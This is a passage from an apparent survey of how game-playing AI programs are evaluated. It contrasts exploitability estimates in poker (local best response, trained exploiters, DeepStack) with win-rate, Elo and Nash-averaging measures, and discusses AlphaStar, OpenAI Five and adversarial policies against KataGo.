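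Baby Tartanian8, the competition's winner, is missing from the table. Lisý and Bowling approached the developers of all three top programs, but only two teams could support the test before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its final strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

Act1 had the lowest figure of the four, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. The evidence that exploitability and win rate rank these two programs in opposite orders is weaker than it looks. *DeepStack* describes them as statistically indistinguishable in direct play. The exploitability figures are lower bounds, so a better opponent might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot. The gap between the two figures also depends on the bet sizes used in the test. It is about 1,400 milliblinds with pot-sized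 and all-in bets, but about 460 with 56 bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling claim only that a program that does substantially better against local best response is likely to be closer to an equilibrium.

Local best response won most of its chips with pot-sized and all-in bets alone. The programs had almost always trained on those bet sizes, so they could respond without translating them to other sizes. Recent competition programs had also generally come close to solving their own simplified games, so Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to the way the programs grouped hands.

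### A program that looked unbeatable

To see what happens without that grouping, Lisý and Bowling tested a fifth program, called Full Cards. It distinguished every hand but had trained with only two bet sizes, the pot and all in. Even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, its strategy took up almost two terabytes. The table shows its results against different counter-strategies.

| Counter-strategy | Winnings against Full Cards (milliblinds per hand) |
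|---|---|
| Local best response: fold, call, pot-sized bet, all in; last two rounds | −536 |
| Full best response limited to the same actions | 90 |
| Local best response: 56 bet sizes; all four rounds | 1,607 |
| Local best response: fold, call, smallest legal bet, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, all in | 1,849 |
| Local best response: 56 bet sizes; last two rounds | 2,403 |

In the first test, local best response lost heavily to Full Cards, a program that a fuller search could beat. The method's measured shortfall in this case was 626 milliblinds per hand. From the first result alone, someone might have concluded that Full Cards was close to an equilibrium.

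The fuller search also missed the main problem, which was how Full Cards handled unfamiliar bet sizes. It found the best response using only pot-sized and all-in bets, so its result of 90 milliblinds is a lower bound on exploitability in the real game, where players can bet any amount. When an opponent bet other amounts, Full Cards had to translate them into sizes it knew, and it lost over 2,000 milliblinds. Translating at random to one of the nearby known sizes reduced the loss only to about 1,981, with a margin of error of 224.

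But more options did not always help. Against Hyperborean 2013, local best response won 1,048 when it could only fold or call, but 619 when it could use 56 bet sizes in all four rounds. Timbers and colleagues mention another case in which results against one fixed strategy ranged from −867 to 46, depending on the permitted actions.

### DeepStack under the same test

Lisý and Bowling also helped to develop DeepStack, a no-limit program that beat a group of professional players in late 2016. DeepStack solves a small part of the game at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy, and uses neural networks to estimate the value of play beyond that part. It starts from the actual cards and bets, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet. Local best response can query its action probabilities because they come from a fixed calculation that doesn't adapt to the opponent.

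Local best response lost to DeepStack in every setting. The table compares the results, in milliblinds per hand, with those for Full Cards, which played with smaller stacks.

| Actions available to local best response | Against Full Cards | Against DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | −424 | −428 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets in the last two rounds | −536 | −383 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 2,403 | −775 |
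| 56 bet sizes in the second round only | 1,008 | −602 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about DeepStack, because Full Cards did about as well in them and was still highly exploitable. The other two are stronger evidence. Unusual bet sizes were what made Full Cards so exploitable, but they did not work against DeepStack. The developers added the last setting because DeepStack depends most on its neural networks in the second round, and that attack failed too. The test is therefore good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large weaknesses that came from grouping hands and translating bets.

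It puts no upper limit on what a better opponent could win. The *DeepStack* paper lists the program's lower bound as 0, with a note that the method could not identify a positive one, and concludes that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. An upper limit has to come from a proof or an exact calculation. The developers did prove one for an idealized version of the program. If the networks' estimates are off by less than ε and the program runs *T* rounds of its solving algorithm at each decision, its exploitability is below

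$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a handful of bet sizes when it looks ahead, and that shortcut voids the guarantee. The program that beat the professionals therefore has no known upper limit on its exploitability, and no useful lower one.

### Training an exploiter

Local best response assumes that both players will check or call to the end, a poker rule of thumb with no obvious equivalent in many other games. Timbers and colleagues replace this rule with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn more reward. When the opponent's strategy is fixed, its moves can be treated as chance events, so the other player faces an ordinary single-player problem of the kind reinforcement learning is designed to solve. The optimal solution is a best response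 to the fixed strategy.

Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many continuations of the game. At each decision, the exploiter follows these steps.

1. Use Bayes' rule and the program's known probabilities to calculate how likely each possible hidden state is, as local best response does. Then draw one at random.
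2. Play forward from that state. On its own turns, the exploiter favours actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. On the program's turns, it draws an action from the program's strategy.
3. On reaching a position that is new to the search, stop and ask the neural network for an estimate of the final result. Add that estimate to the averages for the positions along the way.
4. Repeat many times, then choose an action according to how often the search tried each one.

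After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the results and the search's choices, which improves the next searches. The search keeps one set of averages for each information set, so the exploiter cannot act as if it saw its opponent's cards. Earlier versions of the search did not draw hidden states with the correct probabilities, so they could miss the best response no matter how long they ran.

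If a program is slow to query, or gives only its actions and not their probabilities, researchers can still build an exploiter by training a second network to imitate the program and searching against the imitation. This weakens the exploiter, but whatever it wins from the real program is still a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers report that calculating an exact best response in Leduc hold'em takes 30 microseconds, while training an approximate one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. The method makes sense only where the exact calculation is infeasible.

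### How close the trained exploiter comes

Timbers and colleagues checked ISMCTS-BR on opponents whose exploitability they could calculate or estimate in other ways. Against players that chose every action at random, it found at least 95% of the exact value in most games and 90% in limit hold'em. Against strategies that ignore their cards, it found 89% to 100% in limit hold'em and 77% to 100% in a version of no-limit hold'em with two bet sizes. Some of the no-limit percentages may be too low, because the researchers calculated them relative to an upper limit of 50 big blinds per hand instead of an exact value.

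The next table compares the two methods in limit hold'em. It lists NashConv, which is twice the exploitability, in milliblinds per hand.

| Strategy in limit hold'em | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Local best response does slightly better against the player that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for that player. The method finds only about 65% of the exact value against the random player, because the assumption is wrong there.

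These opponents are very weak. For a harder test, Timbers and colleagues stopped the CFR+ algorithm after ten iterations in several small games, which produced strategies partway to an equilibrium. ISMCTS-BR found between 95% and 99.9% of their exploitability. With more CFR+ iterations, ISMCTS-BR's estimates stayed close to the exact values, but as exploitability nears zero, a small error becomes a large percentage of it. Even if an exploiter finds 95% of a large weakness in a small game, researchers can't infer what fraction of a subtle weakness it would find in no-limit hold'em.

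The researchers used ISMCTS-BR to estimate the exploitability of the poker program Slumbot. Slumbot's developer, Eric Jackson, supplied data files from 2016, which they ran with newer code and the settings he thought were closest to the original. Using only pot-sized and all-in bets, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 milliblinds per hand from this reproduction. That is more than Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand, and more than the 522 and 763 that local best response had won from the original when it could act freely in all four rounds.

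Yet local best response had won 4,020 from the original Slumbot when Lisý and Bowling applied it only from the third round. If the reproduction was faithful, the trained exploiter won less than a third of what this simple rule had won with one well-chosen restriction. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the hand-tuning was important, and they consider it an advantage of their method that it found so much without any. The larger figure is still the better one for estimating Slumbot's exploitability.

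Training an exploiter can also fail from the outset. The earlier version of the paper describes an attempt to exploit chess programs at successive stages of their training. The exploiter beat the program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect that it never found a way to win and so had nothing to learn from. Their published experiments also include Go programs modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board game program.

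### Exploiters with a fixed budget in 2026

Recent work often uses a simpler exploiter, trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for a set number of steps. It only needs to play against the program many times, without search or access to the program's probabilities.

Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests such an exploiter in two small, randomly generated games where he could calculate the equilibrium. He trained the exploiter against that equilibrium using DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the long-run reward of each action. A best response would have scored exactly 0, and the exploiter scored −0.027 and −0.082. Ding takes this as evidence that the exploiter comes very close to a best response.

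The shortfall is small compared with the scores of the weaker programs he tested, which ranged up to 1.239, so the test separates bad strategies from good ones. But it can't reliably rank the good ones, because the shortfall is not small compared with their scores. In the second game, the two leading training methods scored 0.017 and 0.071, a difference of 0.054, which is less than the exploiter's own error against the equilibrium.

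Ding then ran the same kind of test on six two-player video games whose exploitability can't be computed exactly. In *Boxing*, an exploiter scored 99 against a program trained by ordinary self-play. This training sometimes produced a fighter that hid in a corner, where an average opponent might never reach it. Once the exploiter got there, it won easily. A score that high proves a weakness, even though the exploiter had limited training.

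The *Boxing* exploiter scored −90 against Nash-DQN, one of the thesis's own methods. These games are symmetric, so an exploiter could score zero on average by copying its opponent's strategy. The exploiter was therefore far from a best response, and the strategy's real exploitability could be anything from zero upwards. Ding reads scores of zero or below as showing that a strategy is not exploitable, but it would be safer to treat this one as *DeepStack* treated its own negative results, as a failure to find a positive bound.

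Ding also checked whether his exploiters had trained too briefly by training them for 50,000 games instead of 10,000. The strategies stayed hard to exploit in four of the five games he retested. The exception was *Double Dunk*, a basketball game in which each player controls a team of two. Nash-DQN had scored −0.539 in that game in the shorter test.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, include the exploiters' training budget in the definition of their measure. The NashDreamer method trains programs partly on imagined games, generated by a learned model of the rules, so that they need fewer real ones. Holeček and Lisý computed exact NashConv in three smaller games. For a 13-card version of Goofspiel and for Battleship on a five-by-five grid, they froze each trained program and, for each seat, trained ten exploiters against it for 3,000 steps with PPO, another standard algorithm. Each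 exploiter then played 100,000 games. They added together the highest average score from each seat. With so many games, luck has little influence on which exploiter scores highest.

Holeček and Lisý describe the result as a lower bound on NashConv that is comparable only with results at the same budget. In Goofspiel, RNaD, a standard training algorithm, reached 0.356 on its own and 0.168 inside NashDreamer. In Battleship, NashDreamer made almost no difference to RNaD (1.155 without it and 1.169 with it) but improved another algorithm, MMD, from 1.022 to 0.817.

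The Goofspiel programs showed no difference in win rate when they played each other. Holeček and Lisý consider the exploiters' results a more reliable measure of quality, because a match tests a program against only one opponent. That is reasonable, but the comparison also assumes that 3,000 steps of training uncover a similar share of each program's weaknesses. If NashDreamer's strategies were just as exploitable but harder for PPO to learn to beat, they would get the same low scores.

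The exact results give some support to the researchers' interpretation because they don't depend on any exploiter. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, NashDreamer with RNaD reached the final exploitability of RNaD alone after about a quarter as many real games. In Leduc hold'em, however, NashDreamer's default settings made the programs more exploitable because the learned model dealt the hidden cards incorrectly.

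## Win rate, and how AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were judged

### An average over a pool

To measure a program's win rate, researchers need only opponents and enough games. Let *p*(*A*, *j*) be the probability that program *A* beats opponent *j*, and let *q*ⱼ be the share of its games that *A* plays against *j*. Then the win rate is

$$W(A) = \sum_j q_j \, p(A, j), \qquad \sum_j q_j = 1$$

Whoever runs the test chooses the opponent pool's shares *q*ⱼ, deliberately or not, and that choice can decide which program comes first, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives results for three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy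 version, the policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version.

The table turns these results into win rates for four different pools. It counts a program's games against itself as half won.

| Opponent pool | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all three | 53% | 60% | 37% |
| 80% value version, 10% each of the others | 51% | 39% | 53% |
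| 80% policy version, 10% each of the others | 65% | 53% | 11% |
| 80% Zen, 10% each of the others | 44% | 88% | 46% |

Each program comes first in at least one row, although the head-to-head results are the same throughout.

### Ratings and the single scale

Raw win rates are hard to compare when players face different opponents. Someone who wins 60% of her games against grandmasters is better than someone who wins 90% against beginners. Rating systems try to correct for this by giving each player a number that also accounts for the strength of her opponents. In the best-known system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, the predicted probability that *A* beats *B* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

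$$\hat{p}(A, B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected result moves more points. If the most a game can move is 32 points, a common setting, a 76% favourite gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing. The ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches her actual number.

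The formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale. If *A* beats *B* at odds of 3 to 1 and *B* beats *C* at 3 to 1, then *A* must beat *C* at 9 to 1. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities only if, for every three players,

$$\log\frac{p(A,B)}{p(B,A)} + \log\frac{p(B,C)}{p(C,B)} + \log\frac{p(C,A)}{p(A,C)} = 0$$

A cycle, in which *A* usually beats *B*, *B* usually beats *C* and *C* usually beats *A*, always breaks this rule because all three terms are positive. In rock-paper-scissors, the three throws receive equal ratings, so Elo predicts a 50% chance for every pairing, even though the winner is certain. The three Go programs also form a cycle. Their Elo ratings predicted that the policy version would beat the value version 59% of the time, but it won 30%. They also predicted that the value version would beat Zen 58% of the time, but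 it won 40%.

Elo can also fail without a cycle. If *A* beats *C* at odds of only 3 to 1 in the example above, the order of the three players is clear, but no set of ratings gives the right odds for all three pairs. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often like this, and *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most of them as a mixture of ranked and cyclic parts. The mixture can vary with skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports a spinning-top pattern, with the most cycles among players of middling strength and few among the strongest.

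One remedy is to give each program extra numbers that describe its style, alongside the one for its strength. With two extra numbers per program, Balduzzi and colleagues correctly predicted the favourite in all three Go pairings. Some improvement was bound to follow, because a model with more adjustable numbers can fit the same results more closely.

### Copies of the same opponent

Ratings and win rates also depend on how many similar opponents are in the pool. Suppose *A* beats *B* 99% of the time, *B* beats *C* 99% of the time and *C* beats *A* 99% of the time. In a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, each wins half its games. If someone enters a second copy of *C*, *B* now has two easy opponents and rises to 66%, while *A* has two hard ones and falls to 34%, though neither plays any differently. A developer could add copies on purpose, but the same effect occurs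 when several teams build their programs in the same way.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which such copies do not affect. They treat the table of results as a game in which two people each choose a program to play for them. They find the equilibrium of that game, choosing the most evenly spread one if there are several, and score every program by its average result against the equilibrium mixture. In the example, the mixture gives *A*, *B* and *C* a third each. When the second copy of *C* is added, the mixture splits *C*'s third between the two copies, and all the scores remain equal.

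Nash averaging put the human player in a tie for first place when it was applied to 20 players and 54 Atari games. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that programs had looked better than humans because the usual set of games favoured the programs' skills. But with Nash averaging, a small change in the results can shift the equilibrium abruptly, and the user loses control over which opponents count. The most important limitation is that the equilibrium covers only the programs in the table, so if none of them beats the leader, Nash averaging cannot show that another program could.

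### Luck and the number of games

If a program has the same chance *p* of winning each of *n* independent games, its measured win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Playing four times as many games halves the error in a measured win rate. The best-known results for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are based on anywhere from two games to more than seven thousand. The table gives the range of true win rates consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

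| Result | Games won | Measured win rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against the world champions, 2019 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| AlphaStar against two professionals, 2018 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| AlphaStar against high-ranked players online, 2019 | 61 of 90 | 68% | 57% to 77% |
| OpenAI Five against the public, 2019 | 7,215 of 7,257 | 99.4% | 99.2% to 99.6% |

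A program that loses more often than it wins could easily win two games in a row. The last range is very narrow, but it accounts only for luck. If the public was an unsuitable pool of opponents, more games against it would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The calculation also assumes that the program has the same chance of winning every game, although a team that has found a way to beat it can use that method again.

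### AlphaStar's private wins and public loss

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in private. StarCraft II players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. The early AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018, although Protoss was not his usual race. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a higher-ranked Protoss specialist, 5–0. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports that AlphaStar used a different strategy in each game against TLO, so he had little chance to learn from one game to the next.

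In January 2019 MaNa played AlphaStar again, live on stream, and won. This version could no longer see more of the map than a human player does, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* notes that the program lost as soon as it gave up one of its superhuman advantages. One game can't establish that the restricted view caused the loss, though it may have. Vinyals and colleagues call the losing program an early prototype, so more than the view had changed, and MaNa had already played five games against its predecessor.

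### Ninety games on the public ladder

For the main test, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official online service, where players compete for a rating called MMR. The program now had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could perform at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Battle.net chose the maps and opponents. Opponents had agreed that they might face AlphaStar, but they didn't know when they were playing it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quotes David Silver, a project leader, as wanting to know how well "this pool of humans" would do against the program.

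Vinyals and colleagues tested three versions of AlphaStar. The first had only learned to imitate human games. The other two had also trained against other programs, one for 27 days and the other for 44.

| Version | Games per race | Total games | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised | 30 | 90 | Above 84% |
| AlphaStar Mid | 60 | 180 | In the top 0.5% |
| AlphaStar Final | 30 | 90 | Above 99.8% |

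The final version of AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the top league. The comparison group was the roughly 90,000 players active enough to have a league placing on the European server.

AlphaStar's rating placed it above 99.8% of those players, most of whom it never played. That rating depends on the single-scale assumption. In the final test, AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games. This is a modest win rate, but matchmaking gives stronger players stronger opponents, so a rating is more informative than a raw win rate on a ladder. DeepMind's researchers also checked their rating calculation on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, two points below the 6,336 that Battle.net gave him.

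Under the model that Vinyals and colleagues used, a rating based on 30 games has a margin of error of roughly 250 points in each direction, so the 227-point gap between Protoss and Terran could be luck. The imitation-only version averaged 3,699, and the improvement over it is too large to be luck.

Keeping the test blind was difficult. Some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and replays showed actions that would be very hard for a person. DeepMind stopped testing the middle version early, while its rating was still rising, and spread the final version's games across several accounts.

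Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its opponents played as they would against anyone else, but they could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does "not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". MaNa said, in a comment included in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), that as a professional he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a researcher who studies StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and was not close to the level of a world champion. The ladder games could not have confirmed or refuted these expert opinions.

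### Exploiters inside the league

DeepMind judged AlphaStar by its rating but trained it partly for the worst case. DeepMind says that neither ordinary self-play nor fictitious self-play, in which a program plays against all its earlier versions, had produced strong enough programs. It compares its solution to practising with a friend who tries to expose the player's mistakes, whether or not she could beat anyone else.

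They called the resulting group of programs, or agents, the league. For each of the three races, it contained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all learning at the same time. Frozen copies of these agents joined the league at intervals as new opponents, and by the end it contained almost 900 agents.

The main agents are trained to beat every other player. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against saved players, favoring the hardest ones. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and players that the agent can no longer beat. An opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − *x*)ᵏ, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating it and *k* is positive, so an opponent that the agent always beats is never drawn. With *k* = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the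 harder opponent is drawn 25 times as often.

Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the worst result, whereas a uniform draw would maximize the average. They warn that in a game with many cycles, a program trained to maximize its average win rate may become easy to exploit. A counter-strategy that reliably beats the program barely changes that average if it is rare among hundreds of opponents.

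The main exploiters look for those counter-strategies. Each one starts as a program that imitates human play and trains only against the main agents. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against earlier versions of the main agents, which are easier to learn from. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches four billion training steps, the league saves a copy and the exploiter starts again from human imitation. Four billion steps take about a day at the training speed that *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calculates from DeepMind's figures. The league exploiters look for a strategy that beats every saved player, including the exploiters.

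This is an approximate search for a best response, repeated throughout training. It differs from testing a finished program because the main agents keep changing while the exploiters learn. Each search is also short and begins near human play, so it is more likely to find a variation on a human strategy than one unlike anything people do.

Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods in a smaller version of the league, with one map and one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540 against a fixed set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Adding exploiters therefore made the programs stronger on average as well as harder to exploit.

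In another comparison from the same experiment, pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, nearly the same as the 1,540 for the method that mixes self-play with hard past opponents. But the two methods differed clearly in each program's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions. Averaged over training, it was 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixed method.

### What the league could show about new opponents

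As one test of robustness, the researchers trained 17 validation agents outside the league, each committed to a particular strategy, such as building flying units early. The main agents never trained against these opponents but still did better against them over time. This is the most direct evidence that what the main agents learned in the league carried over to unfamiliar play. But the developers chose the 17 strategies from human games and trained the validation agents with the same methods as AlphaStar. An opponent who played in a way that neither people nor these programs had tried would be much less familiar.

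They also computed an equilibrium over all the players in the league, much as Nash averaging does. It gave most of its weight to recent players, which is good evidence that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies. The equilibrium is the mixture of players that is hardest for players in the league to exploit, so, like any score computed from a table of results, it puts no limit on how much a player outside the league could win.

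The main exploiters also became less successful as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents grew more robust, which is probably right. But the exploiters' training time did not increase as the main agents improved, so the same decline would appear if the remaining weaknesses took longer than a day to find.

The league's results also contain many cycles. Among those in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time, around 3,000,000 involved an exploiter and about 200 involved only main agents. A single rating therefore describes the main agents fairly well, since newer ones consistently beat older ones, but it is little help in predicting which exploiter will beat which opponent.

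How much the exploiters find depends on the programs they start from. Han and colleagues, at Tencent, built a similar league for Zerg with 288 graphics processors, far less computing power than DeepMind used. When they copied AlphaStar's set-up, the programs kept improving but settled into a narrow range of strategies within five days. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration and the nature of games between two Zerg players. They restored variety by starting some exploiters from six imitation programs, each trained on human games that featured particular units or strategies. In the first set-up, few exploiters might have succeeded simply because they were all trying the same things.

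Han and colleagues had no access to the official ladder, so they arranged five-game matches against three ranked players. Their program won 5–0, 5–0 and 4–1. These results are encouraging, but 15 games are so few that luck could have affected them a great deal.

### The one-on-one Dota bot

OpenAI had already seen how much the choice of opponents matters. Its first Dota 2 program, in 2017, played one-on-one games, controlling a single character. In the matches that OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists for 7 to 11 August, successive versions won 26 of 27 games against current and former professionals. Sumail, a leading one-on-one specialist, lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable. Both counts exclude a few games he played against an older version.

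The bot lost once, to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then used the wand and other items to recover. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI then added that choice of items to its training games.

The company then set up the bot at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship, and invited people to beat it by any means they could. They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of successful attack:

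- A player could draw the bot's "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base, into chasing her around the map. Dozens of them would follow her, and the bot's tower eventually fell to the soldiers on her side.
- Two cheap items made a player faster than the bot at the start, which was enough for a quick kill. She then had to use that lead to kill it once more.
- Several highly skilled players killed the bot early by landing three to five difficult attacks in quick succession.

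Chasing soldiers around the map is little like a normal game, and an opponent who was just trying to play well would have no reason to do it. The last attack is different, since those players beat the bot at the kind of fighting it did well. OpenAI does not say how many of the 1,000 games people won, so there is no win rate to compare with the professionals' results. The two groups also had different aims. The professionals played a handful of games each and mostly relied on their usual skills, while the public had many attempts and was openly invited to look for odd tactics.

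OpenAI thought it could fix such problems in the one-on-one game the way it had handled Pajkatt's trick, by adding the missing situation to training. It expected the full five-against-five game to need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI Five played that version with restrictions. Teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, or characters, and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI's programmers also wrote fixed rules for some of the program's decisions, including the order in which its heroes bought items.

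Berner and colleagues list OpenAI Five's major matches. In early August 2018 it beat a team of Dota commentators and former players 2–1. A few days later it lost a private match 2–1 to Team Secret, a professional team. At The International that month it lost both games, to paiN Gaming after 52 minutes and to a team of Chinese veterans after 45.

Over the following months, OpenAI Five won ten private games in a row against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it played OG, the reigning world champions, in public and won 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since the previous summer mainly to eight times as much training computation. OpenAI also reports that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost at The International. This figure exaggerates the gap, because the two versions played on the then-current release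 of Dota, which the older version had never trained on.

Two games against the best human team are better evidence of skill than two games against an average one, and the results are consistent with the ten earlier private wins. But OG played only one match against the program, in a version of Dota with far fewer heroes than the team was used to, and had little time to look for weaknesses.

For everyday monitoring, OpenAI used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo's. OpenAI Five played against 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of itself. Random play was rated 0 and the version that beat OG was rated 254, with a lead of about 8.3 points meaning an 80% chance of winning. The rating was an easy way to check that training was still working. However, a weakness shared by every version would hardly have affected it, because none of the opponents exploited that weakness.

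### The public tries to break OpenAI Five

OpenAI had seen people find ways to beat its one-on-one bot and did not know whether the same would happen to OpenAI Five. It therefore let anyone play the program online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. There, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,140 of those wins were games the humans abandoned, sometimes right after the teams had chosen their heroes. Without these games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%. Most of the players who left were probably losing or expected to lose, so excluding their games may slightly understate the program's strength, but it changes the win rate only a little.

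The distribution of the losses is more informative. Only 29 teams won a game, and one of them won ten in a row, accounting for nearly a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that only three other teams won at least three in a row.

According to ONE Esports, the team with the long streak avoided large fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at, and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. They intercepted the program's soldiers before they could reach the team's base, which kept the buildings there much harder to damage. They used invisibility to escape and bought items that are good for destroying buildings. Once the program's central structure was exposed, they destroyed it before the program's heroes returned to defend it.

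A team with an even chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and very few teams in the Arena had close to an even chance. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the streak, and this team had most likely found an approach that beat OpenAI Five more often than not. Its ten victories lowered OpenAI Five's overall win rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

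In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman says that players worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but nobody found the easy tricks that work on hand-programmed bots. The record largely supports him. It took 459 games and more than six hours for anyone to win, and the players who did were highly ranked on average. OpenAI Five was also much harder to break than the one-on-one bot. According to ONE Esports, Brockman also conceded that the scripted parts of the program were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, although the program could still learn to deal with invisibility.

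### Why there is no exploitability figure

In a match with equal sides, each side should win half the time, so the game value is known and only the best response has to be found. Because it couldn't be calculated exactly, someone would have had to train exploiters, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI published a systematic search of that kind against its finished program. Even with access to the programs, outsiders would have needed a great deal of computing power. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* puts the cost of training the AlphaStar league at about $3.2 million at public cloud prices. The league had 12 learning programs with equal shares of the hardware, so training a single exploiter on the same scale would have cost roughly $270,000.

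OpenAI's own results provide a lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability, although Berner and colleagues don't present them that way. After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original computation. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Any legal opponent's winnings set a lower bound on exploitability, so OpenAI Five was exploitable by at least 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48 in probability of winning, where the maximum for any program is 0.5.

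By this measure, OpenAI Five was almost as exploitable as a program can be, even though it had beaten the world champions. Rerun beat it through stronger all-round play, at a level no human team had shown, rather than by exploiting a particular weakness. Exploitability counts every possible opponent equally, including those that nobody will meet, and a lower bound of 0.48 does not show whether a program has one simple flaw or has only been surpassed by a stronger player.

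### The case for win rate

Win rate measures what the developers of these programs set out to achieve. Berner and colleagues say they wanted to maximize the probability of beating professional human experts, so a match against professionals is the natural test. A best response that no person could discover or carry out would not affect the result. Win rate also rises when a program takes advantage of weak opponents, and it can be measured for programs that are secret or that adapt as they play.

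All of this depends on the test pool resembling the opponents that the program will later face. AlphaStar's test pool resembled them closely because the anonymous ladder was the intended setting. The resemblance would have been weaker if DeepMind had left the program online under its own name, since players could then have studied its replays and shared what worked. ONE Esports reports that players in the Arena had begun discussing OpenAI Five's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. The Arena closed after four days, before anyone could see how many other teams would learn to repeat the ten-game streak. Researchers can look for such winning strategies without waiting for the public by training exploiters against finished programs.

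## What a high win rate can hide

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of search against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The exploiter they trained won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost to beginners.

The result is one example of how a program can beat every opponent in its pool and still lose to a weak player outside it. Suppose a program misplays one unusual type of position, which comes up in a fraction δ of its games against the pool. The error can only affect those games, so correcting it would raise the program's win rate by at most δ. If δ is one in 10,000, that is 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who can steer every game into that type of position might win nearly every time. Self-play does little to remove the error,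 because the program gets almost no practice in positions that its own moves rarely produce.

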